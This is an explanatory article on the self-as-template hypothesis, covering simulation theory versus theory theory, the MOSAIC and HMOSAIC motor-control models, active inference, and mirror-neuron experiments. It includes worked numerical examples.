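# Using a model of oneself to predict other agents: the self-as-template hypothesis and its limits

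## What does it mean to predict another agent with a model of oneself?

Anything that acts among other agents has to guess what they will do next, as when a driver guesses whether the car in front is about to turn or a chess player guesses the opponent's reply. One way to guess is to work out what one would do in the other agent's situation and expect it to do the same. The *self-as-template hypothesis* is the claim that agents predict others this way, by reusing the input-output mappings that produce their own behaviour. An *input-output mapping* is the rule that determines what an agent does from what it perceives and wants, whether neurons or a computer program carry it out. Most of the literature is about how people work out what other people think, feel and intend, but the hypothesis doesn't require either the predictor or the agent it predicts to be human.

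### A puddle, predicted twice

Suppose a woman is walking towards a puddle and a bystander expects her to step around it. Robert Gordon's *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* discusses a case like this, which shows two different ways to reach the same prediction.

The bystander may put himself in the pedestrian's place and imagine that the puddle is in his own path. Since he dislikes wet feet and tends to keep moving, he decides in imagination to step to the side. Instead of acting on that decision, he expects her to step aside. He does not need to know anything about pedestrians in general to make this prediction.

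Or he may apply the rule that people tend to avoid puddles, and infer that she will avoid this one. This inference doesn't depend on his own feelings about wet feet, so a man who loved splashing could make the prediction equally well.

The two methods agree about ordinary puddles, so it is hard to tell from someone's correct predictions which one they used. Gordon therefore considers a less ordinary case, whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race will go around a puddle on the track and lose time or run through it. He knows no rule about that. He reports that he projects his own competing desires, and that his answer depends on details such as whether it is a practice run or a real race. He suspects that the rule about ordinary puddles also came from projection, since he has never studied how people react to them. This is one man's report on his own thinking, and someone who thinks we predict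 by rules can reply that the sprinter falls under a more general rule, that people do what they think will get them what they most want.

That reply is the central claim of *theory theory*, the view that people understand other minds by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. This knowledge is supposed to be tacit. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares it with knowledge of grammar. A speaker can tell that a sentence is ill-formed without being able to state the rule it breaks, and someone can similarly use laws linking beliefs, desires and actions without putting them into words. Some theory theorists think children build up this knowledge roughly as scientists do, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate.

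*Simulation theory* is the rival view, that people understand other minds by re-enacting their states with their own mental processes. On this view, people don't need a store of facts about what makes others tick, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it, "we just do the ticking for them". The entry borrows a comparison from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols. An engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or by building a model of the plane and running a simulation. The first method resembles theory theory and the second resembles simulation theory, except that people don't have to build a model of a mind, because their own mind already serves as one.

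Simulation theory is the self-as-template hypothesis applied to minds. The hypothesis is broader, since the reused mapping might govern only movement, as in the MOSAIC model of motor control.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument from analogy is meant to justify the belief that other people have minds. It holds that a person knows how their own experience goes with their own body, and so can infer that other bodies have the same sort of experience. Simulation theory is meant to describe how people in fact arrive at such a belief, whether or not it is justified, though *The intersubjective endeavor of psychopathology research* treats simulation as the same argument under a newer name.

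The modern theory dates from 1986, when two philosophers each published a version of it. One was Jane Heal, whose essay *Replication and Functionalism* (reprinted in 2003) contrasts a "replicative" strategy for understanding people with a "functional" one. In the functional strategy, we look at other people much as we look at stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose insides we must guess at from their outward behaviour. Heal thought it far more plausible that we use the replicative strategy.

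The other was Gordon, who began with how people predict themselves. His example, which Davies quotes, is the sound of footsteps from the basement. To predict what I would do if I heard it, I pretend that I hear it and ask what to do now. The footsteps are make-believe, but much of what I use to decide is real, including the facts that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. The make-believe decision therefore forms much as a real one would. Gordon then extended the method to other people, provided that one makes "adjustments for relevant differences".

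Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989 and described the mechanism in more detail. He proposed that the predictor feeds pretend beliefs and desires into their ordinary decision-making process while it runs "off-line", disconnected from action. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example. Frank is standing outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside, so he decides to go in. I am somewhere else and not thirsty. If I imagine having his desire and belief, my own decision-making process produces an imagined decision to go in, which I attribute to Frank and don't act on myself.

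### Why reuse one's own machinery, and when it is safe

Predicting others with a model of oneself is attractive because it takes fewer resources than using a theory, which the predictor has to acquire, store and apply. Gordon asks why a system would build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. The system already has a decision-making process because it needs one to act.

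Simulation also removes the need to list the exceptions to a rule. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is the rule that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, which holds only other things being equal. He may well not be happy if he finds the dollar under his sister's broken money box, and no one has a list of all such cases. A person who imagines being Jimmy does not need one, because the good sense that would keep them from being happy about the find also applies to the imagined Jimmy. Perhaps, then, people simulate even when they seem to be following simple rules, and so catch the cases in which the rule would mislead them.

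Heal wrote in 1986 that simulating others rests on the "one simple assumption" that "they are like me in being thinkers", with the same basic capacities and propensities (quoted in Mitchell, Banaji and Macrae, 2005, *The Link between Social Cognition and Self-referential Thought*). A rule about puddles learned from watching walkers contains information about walkers. A simulation needs Heal's assumption because it contains only the information about the other person that the simulator puts in, and everything else comes from the simulator. Where the other person works differently, the simulation still predicts what the simulator would think or do.

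*Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) illustrates the point with a thought experiment about hearts rather than minds. If I could unhook my heart, feed it pretend inputs and watch what it did, I could predict your pulse after three flights of stairs without knowing any cardiology. But the prediction would be useful only if our hearts were relevantly similar. The similarity has to be real, though I need not have thought about it. Heal uses the example to ask whether using my own heart in this way really differs from having a tacit theory of hearts, but the similarity condition holds either way.

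### The hypothesis stated formally

Call the observer $A$ and the agent under observation $B$. What $B$ does depends partly on its inputs, $x_B$: what it perceives, what it takes to be true, what it is after just now. It depends also on more lasting features that fix how $B$ responds to inputs. These are its parameters, $\theta_B$, and they include its body, its past learning, its standing tastes and the kind of mind it has. If $f$ is the mapping, then $B$'s action is

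$$a_B = f(x_B;\ \theta_B).$$

$A$ has no direct access to $x_B$ or to $\theta_B$. According to the self-as-template hypothesis, $A$ makes an estimate of the inputs, written $\hat{x}_B$, and for the parameters substitutes its own:

$$\hat{a}_B = f(\hat{x}_B;\ \theta_A).$$

A theory theorist would replace the right-hand side with a separate function $g(\hat{x}_B)$, which encodes knowledge about how agents behave and which $A$ does not use to make its own decisions.

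In the crudest version of the method, $A$ uses its own inputs instead of estimating $B$'s, so that $\hat{x}_B = x_A$. Gordon calls this "total projection". It works well enough for two people facing the same puddle, but usually $A$ has to allow for where $B$ is standing and what $B$ has seen. Gordon thinks a good simulator can also partly alter $\theta_A$ for the occasion, much as an actor gets into a part. It is unclear how far anyone can do that without drawing on knowledge about the character.

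$A$ can also use the equation in reverse, to explain $B$'s actions rather than predict them. After seeing $B$ act, $A$ looks for the inputs that would have made $A$ act the same way and takes those to be $B$'s reasons. This uses the same substitution as prediction and has the same risks.

### Three ways to be wrong

The formula can fail in three places. The labels used here are not standard, and the literature does not divide them in quite this way.

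*Input error* occurs when a predictor gives its own system wrong information about the other's situation, beliefs or goals, so that $\hat{x}_B$ differs from $x_B$. For example, the walker is looking at her phone and has not seen the puddle. The bystander assumes she has seen it and predicts that she will step around it, but she walks into it.

*Mapping mismatch* occurs when the other agent responds differently from oneself to the same inputs, because $\theta_B$ differs from $\theta_A$. A four-year-old sees the puddle clearly and jumps in it, so better information about what the child can see would not have helped predict the jump.

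*Leakage* happens when one's own present knowledge, feelings or wants enter the simulation. The bystander knows that the puddle hides a deep hole and that the walker doesn't know this, but he still half expects her to walk around it. He estimated her beliefs correctly, but the input to his simulation, $\tilde{x}_B$, was something between her beliefs and his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the remedy as "quarantining" one's own states and notes that it takes effort. A well-known example of failing to do this is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know.

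Where the action is a quantity, such as the length of a detour, the total error splits exactly into these parts:

$$a_B - f(\tilde{x}_B;\theta_A) = \underbrace{f(x_B;\theta_B) - f(x_B;\theta_A)}_{\text{mapping mismatch}} + \underbrace{f(x_B;\theta_A) - f(\hat{x}_B;\theta_A)}_{\text{input error}} + \underbrace{f(\hat{x}_B;\theta_A) - f(\tilde{x}_B;\theta_A)}_{\text{leakage}}$$

Some invented numbers show why the split matters. Let the walker accept half a metre of detour for every centimetre of depth she believes the puddle to have. She believes it is 4 cm deep, so she goes 2 metres out of her way. The bystander minds wet feet less and would accept only a quarter of a metre per centimetre. He supposes that she takes the puddle to be 6 cm deep. He himself knows it to be 10 cm deep, and this knowledge drags the figure in his simulation up to 8. His prediction is a quarter of 8, or 2 metres,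 which is exactly right. Yet the mapping mismatch was worth 1 metre, and input error and leakage were worth half a metre each in the other direction. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has understood anyone. (The sizes depend on the order in which one swaps the terms, so they are bookkeeping and not measurements.)

The borders are not perfectly sharp either. A taste for splashing could count as a parameter of the child or as a goal that the bystander failed to enter. Here, passing goals count as inputs and standing preferences as parameters. Input error and leakage can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In a classic experiment that Davies describes, a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. When asked where Maxi will look, children aged three to four tend to choose the cupboard. Perhaps they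 never work out what Maxi believes, or perhaps they do but their own knowledge overrides it. Either would produce the same wrong answer.

Still, the parts fit Goldman's earlier conditions for simulation to work. As Davies reports them, the same process must drive both parties, and both must start from the same initial states. Mapping mismatch violates the first condition, while input error and leakage violate the second in different ways.

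### Mirroring and self-projection

People use the word "simulation" for two quite different processes. In *mirroring*, observing an action or feeling quickly and automatically activates the states that go with it in the observer, as when someone sees a face twisted in disgust and feels a touch of disgust. In *self-projection*, a person deliberately imagines being in another's situation and attributes the result to the other. *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds*, a review article in psychology, criticizes most discussions for conflating the two, and links self-projection to a set of brain regions known as the default network.

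Mirroring starts from a visible sign of another person's state, so it needs someone to look at and concerns what that person is doing or feeling now. Self-projection starts from the other person's circumstances, so it can apply to people who are absent and choices that no one has yet faced. A bystander who winces as a walker's foot goes into cold water is mirroring. If he imagines beforehand what he would do in her place, he is self-projecting.

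Mirroring and deliberate imagining do not cover every case. Gordon believes that much projection involves no deliberate imagining. He thinks that, by default, we interpret other people's actions using the facts and wants that guide our own, and correct them when something goes wrong. This is automatic, like mirroring, but it starts from the situation rather than the other person's face.

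## How could a brain run its own motor system on someone else's movements?

The most detailed answer comes from research on motor control, the study of how brains move bodies. In *A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction*, Wolpert, Doya and Kawato (2003) propose that people interpret others' movements with the same circuits that predict and control their own. Their proposal applies the self-as-template hypothesis to movement in enough detail that parts of it run on a computer.

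### Predicting one's own arm

Someone reaching for a cup cannot guide their hand by sight alone. The brain needs about 100 milliseconds to process what the eyes see, plus time to send commands to the muscles, so visual feedback comes too late to guide the start of the movement. A common explanation for how people still move smoothly is that the brain predicts the result of a movement before feedback arrives.

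The brain would do this with a *forward model*, an internal model that predicts the sensory result of a motor command. The forward model receives the command as an *efference copy*, a duplicate of the signal sent to the muscles. An *inverse model* does the opposite, finding the motor command for a desired result. Wolpert and colleagues also call the forward model a "predictor" and the inverse model a "controller".

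Predictors are fairly easy to train, since the brain can compare what it predicted with what happened and adjust. Controllers are harder to train because the brain has to turn the error it sees, such as how far to the left of the target a dart landed, into a change in muscle commands. A good predictor helps because the brain can use it to work out which change in commands would have moved the dart toward the target.

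### A teapot that may be full or empty

The same motor command has different results with different objects, so one predictor and one controller are not enough. A pull that lifts a full teapot gently will jerk an empty one into the air. The MOSAIC model (short for "modular selection and identification for control") handles this with many controllers, each paired with its own predictor to form a *module*. Wolpert and colleagues' simplest example has two modules, one for a full teapot and one for an empty one.

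When someone starts to lift the teapot, the efference copy goes to both predictors. The predictor for an empty teapot predicts that it will lift off early and rise high, while the other predicts that it will lift off later and rise less. If the teapot is empty, the first prediction is closer to what the person sees and feels, so the controller for an empty teapot contributes most to the next command.

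Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, turn this into a formula. Let $d_i$ be the prediction error of module $i$, and assume that errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving out a constant that cancels later, the likelihood of what happened, according to module $i$, is

$$\ell_i = e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by the total for all the modules gives the module's *responsibility*:

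$$\lambda_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}.$$

Responsibilities add up to 1, and the model uses them as weights when it combines the controllers' commands.

Suppose the predictor for an empty teapot is off by 1 cm on the height of the lift, the predictor for a full one is off by 3 cm, and $\sigma$ is 2 cm. The likelihoods are $e^{-1/8} \approx 0.88$ and $e^{-9/8} \approx 0.32$, so the responsibilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. The next command mixes the commands for an empty and a full teapot in those proportions.

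The person may also expect one kind of teapot before touching it. The model then multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability before dividing. If the teapot looks full and the prior for "full" is 0.8, the same errors give a responsibility of only about 0.40 for "empty", and the person keeps treating the teapot mainly as full until more evidence arrives. Haruno and colleagues simulated a similar mistake. They paired a heavy object with a visual shape that had always gone with a light one, and the module for the light object switched on before the movement. Soon after the movement began, the prediction errors activated the module for the heavy object.

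Blending also helps with unfamiliar objects. Haruno and colleagues trained the model on four simulated objects that differed in mass, damping and stiffness, then tested it on a fifth whose properties lay between theirs. The four modules' responsibilities averaged 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, compared with ideal weights of 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. The simulated arm handled the new object about as well as the old ones. The researchers expected worse results for objects outside the training range.

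### Watching instead of moving

To understand someone else's movement, the observer runs the same modules on different inputs, without sending their output to the muscles. The observer's visual system must first recover the actor's state, such as the joint angles from moment to moment. Wolpert and colleagues set aside this hard problem.

Each of the observer's controllers then takes the actor's state and produces the command it would send if the observer's body were in that state. The command goes to the paired predictor instead of the muscles, and the predictor estimates the actor's state a moment later. The observer compares each prediction with the actor's actual movement and converts the errors into responsibilities using the formula above. Repeating this throughout the movement shows which of the observer's modules would have produced each part of it.

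Wolpert and colleagues give the example of a person balancing a walking stick on a finger. The actor uses a handful of modules in some order, and the observer represents the movement as a sequence of their own modules, such as 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4. The actor's modules may be numbered differently, but the observer only needs a module that does the same job as each of them. The sequence is much more compact than a full record of the movement, and the observer can imitate the actor by using the modules in that order.

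The procedure can distinguish two modules only if they would produce visibly different movements. If a person has mastered both kinds of teapot and lifts them along the same smooth path, both modules will predict that path, and an observer cannot tell which kind the person is lifting.

Samejima, Katagiri and colleagues (2006), in *Symbolization and Imitation Learning of Motion Sequence Using Competitive Modules*, tried the method on a simulated acrobot, a two-link robot like a gymnast on a bar, with a motor at the waist but none at the hands. The robot has to swing from hanging to standing upright and stay there. They used four modules, one for each posture in which the robot can balance or hang still.

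The learner observed a swing-up that began with the first link 30 degrees from hanging, then tried one from 15 degrees. Without using the demonstration, it succeeded but spun its second link round unnecessarily. When it used the observed sequence as its prior expectation about which module would be needed, it succeeded without the spin. Learners whose controllers heavily penalized force succeeded only with a demonstration.

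This shows that an agent can use its own modules to interpret another's movement and benefit from doing so. But both acrobots had the same simulated body, and Samejima and colleagues calculated the predictors in advance instead of letting each robot learn its own. The two agents differed in little more than where they started and how much their controllers limited the force they used. The design therefore almost guaranteed that Heal's condition, that the other be like oneself, would hold.

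### From movements to goals

A sequence of modules describes how someone is moving but not what they are trying to do. To account for goals, Wolpert and colleagues use a hierarchical version, HMOSAIC, with several layers of modules. Each higher layer receives the responsibilities of the modules below it and sends back prior probabilities that favour some of those modules over others. The lowest layer handles elements of movement, the middle layers handle sequences, and the highest handles goals. When a person wants a drink of water, a module at the top makes the right sequence more likely in the layers below, and the lowest modules move the arm.

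During observation, the responsibilities would travel up the layers until they reached a goal. Since a goal can be reached in several ways, the observer could imitate the action with the other hand or by another route. If the movement were meaningless, or served a goal the observer had no module for, the process would stop at a lower layer and the observer could only copy the motion.

By 2003, simulations had shown that HMOSAIC could learn to control several objects and learn the order in which they came. The part about understanding other people's actions was still only a design, and Wolpert and colleagues write that they "have yet to simulate the hierarchical action understanding."

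In *Mental state inference using visual control parameters*, Oztop, Wolpert and Kawato (2005) used a simpler architecture to simulate how an observer could infer an actor's goal. The actor reached for one of eight places on a board. The observer did not know where these places were, so it guessed a target, ran its own reaching system towards it without moving, and compared the hand's predicted distance from that point with the distance it observed. It then varied the guess at random, mostly keeping changes that reduced the mismatch. By about halfway through the reach, it had a reliable estimate of the target. Another simulated observer could tell early in a movement whether an actor was grasping a hammer to drive a nail, pull one out or put the hammer away.

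These successes depended on the two agents moving in the same way. When both reached along a spiral, the observer usually found the target, though sometimes late. An observer that reached in straight lines could not find the target of an actor that reached in spirals, or vice versa. Oztop and colleagues also simulated a deceptive actor, which headed for a false target before turning to the real one. An observer that always reached straight for its target was fooled until late in the movement, but one that reached in the same deceptive way identified the real target much earlier.

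The failure with spirals is a mapping mismatch. The observer saw the hand accurately enough, but its own motor system would have moved differently towards the same goal. *Goals and means in action observation* points out that inferring a goal can overcome large differences in bodily measurements, because the observer is free to reach the goal by other means. But Oztop and colleagues' observer had to infer the goal from the path of the hand, and it failed to do so because it expected a different path.

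Herschbach (2008), in *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control*, examines Oztop and colleagues' model and concludes that only part of it is simulation in the philosophers' sense. A forward model represents an arm without resembling one, so on its own it looks more like a theory of arms. The re-enactment occurs when the observer reuses their own planning system while watching, and it goes through states like those of the actor's planning system. A motor version of simulation theory may therefore contain a component that a theory theorist would recognise.

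### Why similar brains should help

Wolpert and colleagues think people use their own motor system to predict others because another person is so hard to model from the outside. They compare influencing a person with controlling an arm. An arm responds within a fraction of a second, while a person may take minutes or days. The brain has direct access to the commands it sends to its own arm and the feedback it receives, but not to the inputs and outputs of another brain. It also cannot run a long series of experiments on another person, who can leave if they dislike one.

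If ordinary learning from signals were enough, they argue, modelling another person should be no different from modelling a pet dog or a humanoid robot. They think human communication is special because human brains are alike, which gives each brain a good first guess about the others. Each brain has already learned how its own states relate to its own actions, so it can start from that when modelling someone else.

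A brain could instead recognise movements only by how they look. Hidden Markov models, which statistically divide a sequence into hidden stages, had recognised recorded body movements this way with moderate success. Wolpert and colleagues expect MOSAIC to do better because controllers produce speech and gestures, so a model that contains controllers resembles their source. They base this expectation on MOSAIC's design and report no direct comparison with hidden Markov models.

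By the same argument, two people with identical modules should read each other's movements perfectly, but no two people are identical. The more their modules differ, the harder it will be for each to represent what the other does, and the less likely they are to infer each other's goals. Oztop and colleagues also concede that simulation alone may not be enough for new behaviour or for agents with a different anatomy.

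For such cases Wolpert and colleagues suggest that a person might learn a whole new HMOSAIC for someone else. They also offer a cheaper possibility, which is to keep one's own system and add structures that model only the difference. They give no formula, but in the notation used earlier for $A$ predicting $B$, the idea amounts to

$$\hat{a}_B = f(\hat{x}_B;\ \theta_A) + \Delta_B(\hat{x}_B),$$

where $\Delta_B$ is a correction that $A$ learns from its mistakes about $B$. Once the bystander at the puddle has learned that the walker accepts twice as long a detour as he would, he can go on using his own response and add as much again for her.

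This requires little modelling of each person as long as people are much alike, since a stranger needs no correction at first and a close friend may need only a small one. It also makes the rival theories harder to tell apart, because the correction is itself a small piece of theory about another person. When two agents are very different, the prediction depends almost entirely on $\Delta_B$, and starting from oneself helps little.

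### When none of one's own modules fits

A person can only make such a correction after noticing that the other is different, and responsibilities are a poor way to tell. If an observer's two best modules miss the actor's next position by 5 cm and 5.5 cm, with $\sigma$ still at 2 cm, their likelihoods are only about 0.044 and 0.023, but dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.66 and 0.34. These are close to the 0.73 and 0.27 in the teapot example, where one module fitted well, even though neither module fits well here.

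Larger errors can make the reading look more certain. If the modules miss by 20 cm and 20.5 cm, the responsibilities are about 0.93 and 0.07. The formula depends on the difference between the squares of the errors, so the same half-centimetre gap shifts the responsibilities more when both errors are large.

Similarly, the three modules in Haruno and colleagues' simulations were equally bad before training, and each got a responsibility of about one third. But fairly even responsibilities can also mean that a blend of modules fits very well, as with the unfamiliar object. Oztop and colleagues' observer had the same limitation with the hammer, because its probabilities for the three intentions had to add up to 1. A grasp for a fourth purpose would still have produced a mixture of those three.

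The likelihoods before the division contain the missing information. They add up to about 1.21 for the teapot and 0.07 for the pair of modules that miss by 5 cm and 5.5 cm. An observer that tracked this total could tell that the actor does not move as the observer would, and switch to another method.

### Predictions in place of commands

A related family of models, *active inference*, has no separate motor commands. On this view, the brain predicts how the limbs will feel during a movement and the muscles make the prediction come true, so the same model serves for acting and perceiving. *Active inference and speech motor control* explains that an observer generates the same predictions as an actor, including those about how the limbs should feel. The observer stays still because the brain gives very little weight to errors in those bodily predictions, while errors in what it sees and hears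 still correct its idea of what the other person is doing. In MOSAIC, the observer stays still because the command goes to a predictor instead of the muscles.

*Predictive coding*, a closely related idea, also has a counterpart to HMOSAIC. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* summarises an account by Kilner and colleagues in which the brain uses its own model to infer the causes of an observed action. This model has levels for muscles, movements, goals and intentions.

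The standard demonstration of active inference in this area is a simulation of handwriting. *Predictions not commands* reports that the pattern generator that produced the writing also recognised it. But the simulation of watching differed from the simulation of writing only in its inputs. *The phantastic organ* describes the agent as receiving the sight of the movement but not the feeling of it, "as if the agent was watching another agent". That other agent was a perfect copy of the observer, so this simulation is an even weaker test than the acrobot of whether the approach works when agents differ.

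Later models work in much the same way. In *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions*, an observer runs several of its own actions in parallel to tell whether someone is grasping an object to pour from it or to move it, which requires both agents to share the same basic movements. *Action perception as hypothesis testing* presents an active-inference model that reproduces where people look while they watch an action. Proietti simulated an architecture for observing, understanding and imitating actions. Engineers have also borrowed the idea, and according to the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, they have used brain-inspired methods especially for robots that work with people.

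### Do people do this?

If observers use their own forward models, disturbing an observer's body should disturb their judgement of someone else's movement. Hilt, Gueugneau and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation*, tested this by vibrating people's hamstrings at 85 hertz, which creates an illusion that the legs are moving. Nine people imagined walking a nine-metre path and later walked it. With the vibration, forward walks took about 8 per cent less time and backward walks about 8 per cent more, whether imagined or real.

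Nine other people then watched someone walk the first three metres of the path. Goggles blocked their view of the rest, and they judged when the walker would arrive. Under vibration they overestimated the duration of a forward walk by about 10 per cent and underestimated that of a backward walk by about 9 per cent, the reverse of the effect on people's own walking. Hilt and colleagues had predicted this reversal, because a vibrated observer's forward model should predict a quick forward walk, making the real walker seem slow by comparison. Vibration at 40 hertz, which causes no illusion, had no such effect. The error also disappeared in another group of six, who saw six metres of the walk instead of three, as it should if sight gradually corrects the prediction.

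If this is right, it is leakage from the observer's own legs into a judgement about someone else's. However, the groups were small, and explaining the reversal requires an extra assumption. During the hidden six metres, the observer has only an internal simulation, which by itself should run fast, as imagined walking did. Hilt and colleagues assume that the mismatch from the first three metres carries over and outweighs that speed. A simple contrast effect, in which other people look slow when one's own legs feel fast, might produce the same reversal without a forward model.

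*Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions* gives similar evidence from dart throwing, where predicting other people's throws affects how people judge their own. Neither experiment tests MOSAIC's more specific claim that several paired modules compete to explain what the observer sees. Recordings from single neurons might reveal such modules, since mirror neurons respond both to an animal's own actions and to those of others. But *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* notes that three decades of research have produced no causal neurophysiological evidence of what the different classes of cells contribute when an animal watches another act.

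## Do mirror neurons represent another's action as one's own?

If an animal's brain uses its own motor system to interpret others' movements, it should contain cells that are active both when the animal acts and when it watches. Researchers in Parma had found such cells years before anyone proposed MOSAIC. *Understanding motor events* (1992) describes neurons in a macaque monkey's premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements. These neurons fired when the monkey grasped, held or tore something, and many also fired when it watched an experimenter make similar movements.

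Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996), in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, named these cells *mirror neurons*. They recorded 532 neurons in area F5, part of the premotor cortex, in two monkeys, and 92 of them fired in both situations. In one test, an experimenter picked up a raisin from a tray and then moved the tray towards the monkey, which took the food. One neuron fired as the experimenter's hand closed on the food, stopped while the tray moved, and fired again when the monkey grasped the food. It responded only weakly when the experimenter used pliers. Another neuron fired when the monkey saw the experimenter grip food between thumb and forefinger, but not when the experimenter mimed the same grip without food.

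A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps, so the neurons that fired during its grasps might have been responding to the sight of a hand. Gallese and colleagues therefore had monkeys grasp in the dark, and all 14 neurons they tested still fired. The firing while monkeys watched others might also have come from small movements of their own, but recordings from their hand and mouth muscles showed no activity.

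As a further check, the team recorded 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, and none fired during observation. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, cite later work that contradicts this result. In that work, 65 of 132 neurons that send signals from the primary motor cortex down towards the spinal cord changed their firing during both acting and watching.

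### What counted as a match

Gallese and colleagues sorted the 92 mirror neurons by how closely the observed and executed actions that made each one fire matched. Twenty-nine (31.5 per cent) were "strictly congruent", meaning that the actions matched in both kind and manner. One of these fired only when a finger dug food out of a hole, whether the finger was the monkey's or the experimenter's. Another 56 (60.9 per cent) were "broadly congruent", which usually meant that a neuron fired when the monkey performed one particular action and when it saw any of two or more actions. The remaining seven showed no clear relationship. The well-known figure that more than 90 per cent of mirror neurons match comes from adding the first two groups.

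Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*, point out a weakness in this figure, since the 1996 classification depended on judging only whether a neuron responded to an action, not how strongly.

Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second at rest. When the monkey acts, it fires 40 times a second for lifting an object, 20 for twisting it and 10 for shifting it sideways. When the monkey watches the same actions, the rates are 10, 20 and 40. The neuron responds to all three actions in both situations, so by the yes-or-no criterion it counts as matching. But a part of the brain that decoded the neuron's firing the same way during observation as during action would mistake a shift for a lift.

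### From matching cells to simulation

In 1998, Gallese and the philosopher Goldman, who had described off-line decision-making, proposed that mirror neurons carry out a primitive form of simulation. They interpreted the firing of these cells when a monkey is about to grasp something as a plan to grasp. When the monkey watches someone else grasp, they argued, the same plan arises, but the brain tags it as the other's and mostly keeps it from reaching the muscles. On this account, the observer can work backwards from a movement to the plan behind it.

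Gallese and Goldman argued that simulation theory predicts this kind of matching and theory theory doesn't. They described the cells modestly, as "a part of, or a precursor to, a more general mind-reading ability". *Do mirror neurons support a simulation theory of mind-reading?* quotes this phrase and argues that the cells do not favour simulation theory over its rival. A theory theorist can accept that some cells fire during both action and observation, and say that their firing during observation merely registers the brain's conclusion that someone is grasping.

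That reply would be less convincing if the detailed pattern of firing were the same when a monkey acts and when it watches. Pomper and colleagues use this as their test. If mirror neurons represent an observed action as though the observer were performing it, they must use a *shared code*, in which the same firing stands for the same action in both cases. Without a shared code, these cells could not be doing what Gallese and Goldman proposed, though finding one would not prove that monkeys understand actions by simulating them.

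Researchers can look for a shared code using *cross-condition decoding*. They train a program, called a classifier, to identify actions from firing rates, using only trials in which the monkey acts. They then test it on trials in which the monkey watches. If the code is shared, this classifier should do as well as one trained on watching.

### Lift, twist or shift

Pomper and colleagues put three identical-looking objects on a rotating table. One could only be lifted, one only twisted and one only shifted to the side. A coloured light showed which action the object in front allowed. Two monkeys performed the actions and, in separate blocks, watched a person opposite them do the same. Because the objects looked alike, a neuron's responses to performed and observed actions could not match merely because it responded to the object's appearance.

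The team recorded 177 mirror neurons and divided each action into 12 time bins, which gave 2,124 bins in all. In 458 of these, a neuron's firing depended on which action the monkey was watching. The team then checked these bins for a shared code in three ways:

| Test for a shared code | Share of the 458 bins that passed | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Same firing rates in acting and watching | 6% | No |
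| Same action gives the highest or lowest rate | 18% | Yes |
| Classifier trained on acting works on watching | 14% | Yes |

About one neuron in five had a shared code at some point by the two looser tests, but nearly all of these had a different code at other times. Only two or three had a shared code whenever they distinguished the observed actions, and these were different neurons in each test.

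At the moment the object reached its final position, a classifier trained on the whole group's activity while the monkey watched identified the observed action every time. A classifier trained on activity while the monkey acted identified it in at most 50 to 60 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 33 per cent. When the researchers chose the best neurons separately for each time bin, this second accuracy rose to as much as 80 per cent, still below that of the classifier trained on watching. Some of the code therefore carries over from acting to watching, but a brain that relied on this shared part would often get the action wrong.

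Part of the mismatch may arise because the monkey and the experimenter face each other. When the experimenter moves an object to his right, the monkey sees it move left, but both see a lifted object move up. If the neurons represent where the object should end up from the monkey's own viewpoint, their responses during acting and watching will match for some actions and not others. One of the neurons reported in 1996 fits this idea. It fired most when the monkey used its right hand and when the experimenter used his left, which are on the same side when the two face each other.

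Pomper and colleagues favour an explanation in which the neurons follow the pursuit of a goal as the observer sees it. On this account, the monkey would use its motor system to keep track of another's action without putting itself in the other's place.

### The same arrangement in different patterns

A group of neurons might show similar activity during acting and watching even if few of the individual neurons do. The firing rates of two neurons at any moment can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. With 50 neurons, the plot needs 50 axes. But neurons' firing rates tend to rise and fall together, so the points stay close to a region with far fewer dimensions, just as a marble rolling on a table stays in a plane within the room. This region is called a *subspace*. If acting and watching share a subspace, the neurons' firing rates vary together in the same patterns during both.

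Zhao and Schieber compared neural activity in three monkeys that reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects and watched a person do the same. For each millisecond, they calculated the subspace in which activity differed among the four objects. This subspace shifted steadily during a trial, both when the monkeys acted and when they watched. But the subspaces for acting and watching overlapped little or not at all in two monkeys, and partly in the third.

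Two separate subspaces can contain the same arrangement of points, just as two maps on different walls can show the same towns as neighbours even if one map is rotated and stretched. *Canonical correlation analysis* can detect this shared arrangement. It finds pairs of directions, one in each set of data, along which the two sets vary together most closely, and gives each pair a score, with 1 for a perfect match.

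Zhao and Schieber compared acting with watching at the moment the monkey or person began to hold the object in place. The three scores averaged 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39, compared with 0.88, 0.74 and 0.55 when they compared some acting trials with others from the same session. So the arrangement was partly the same for acting and watching. In one session, for example, the activity for the sphere was closest to that for one of the cylinders and furthest from that for the button, whether the monkey or the person was acting.

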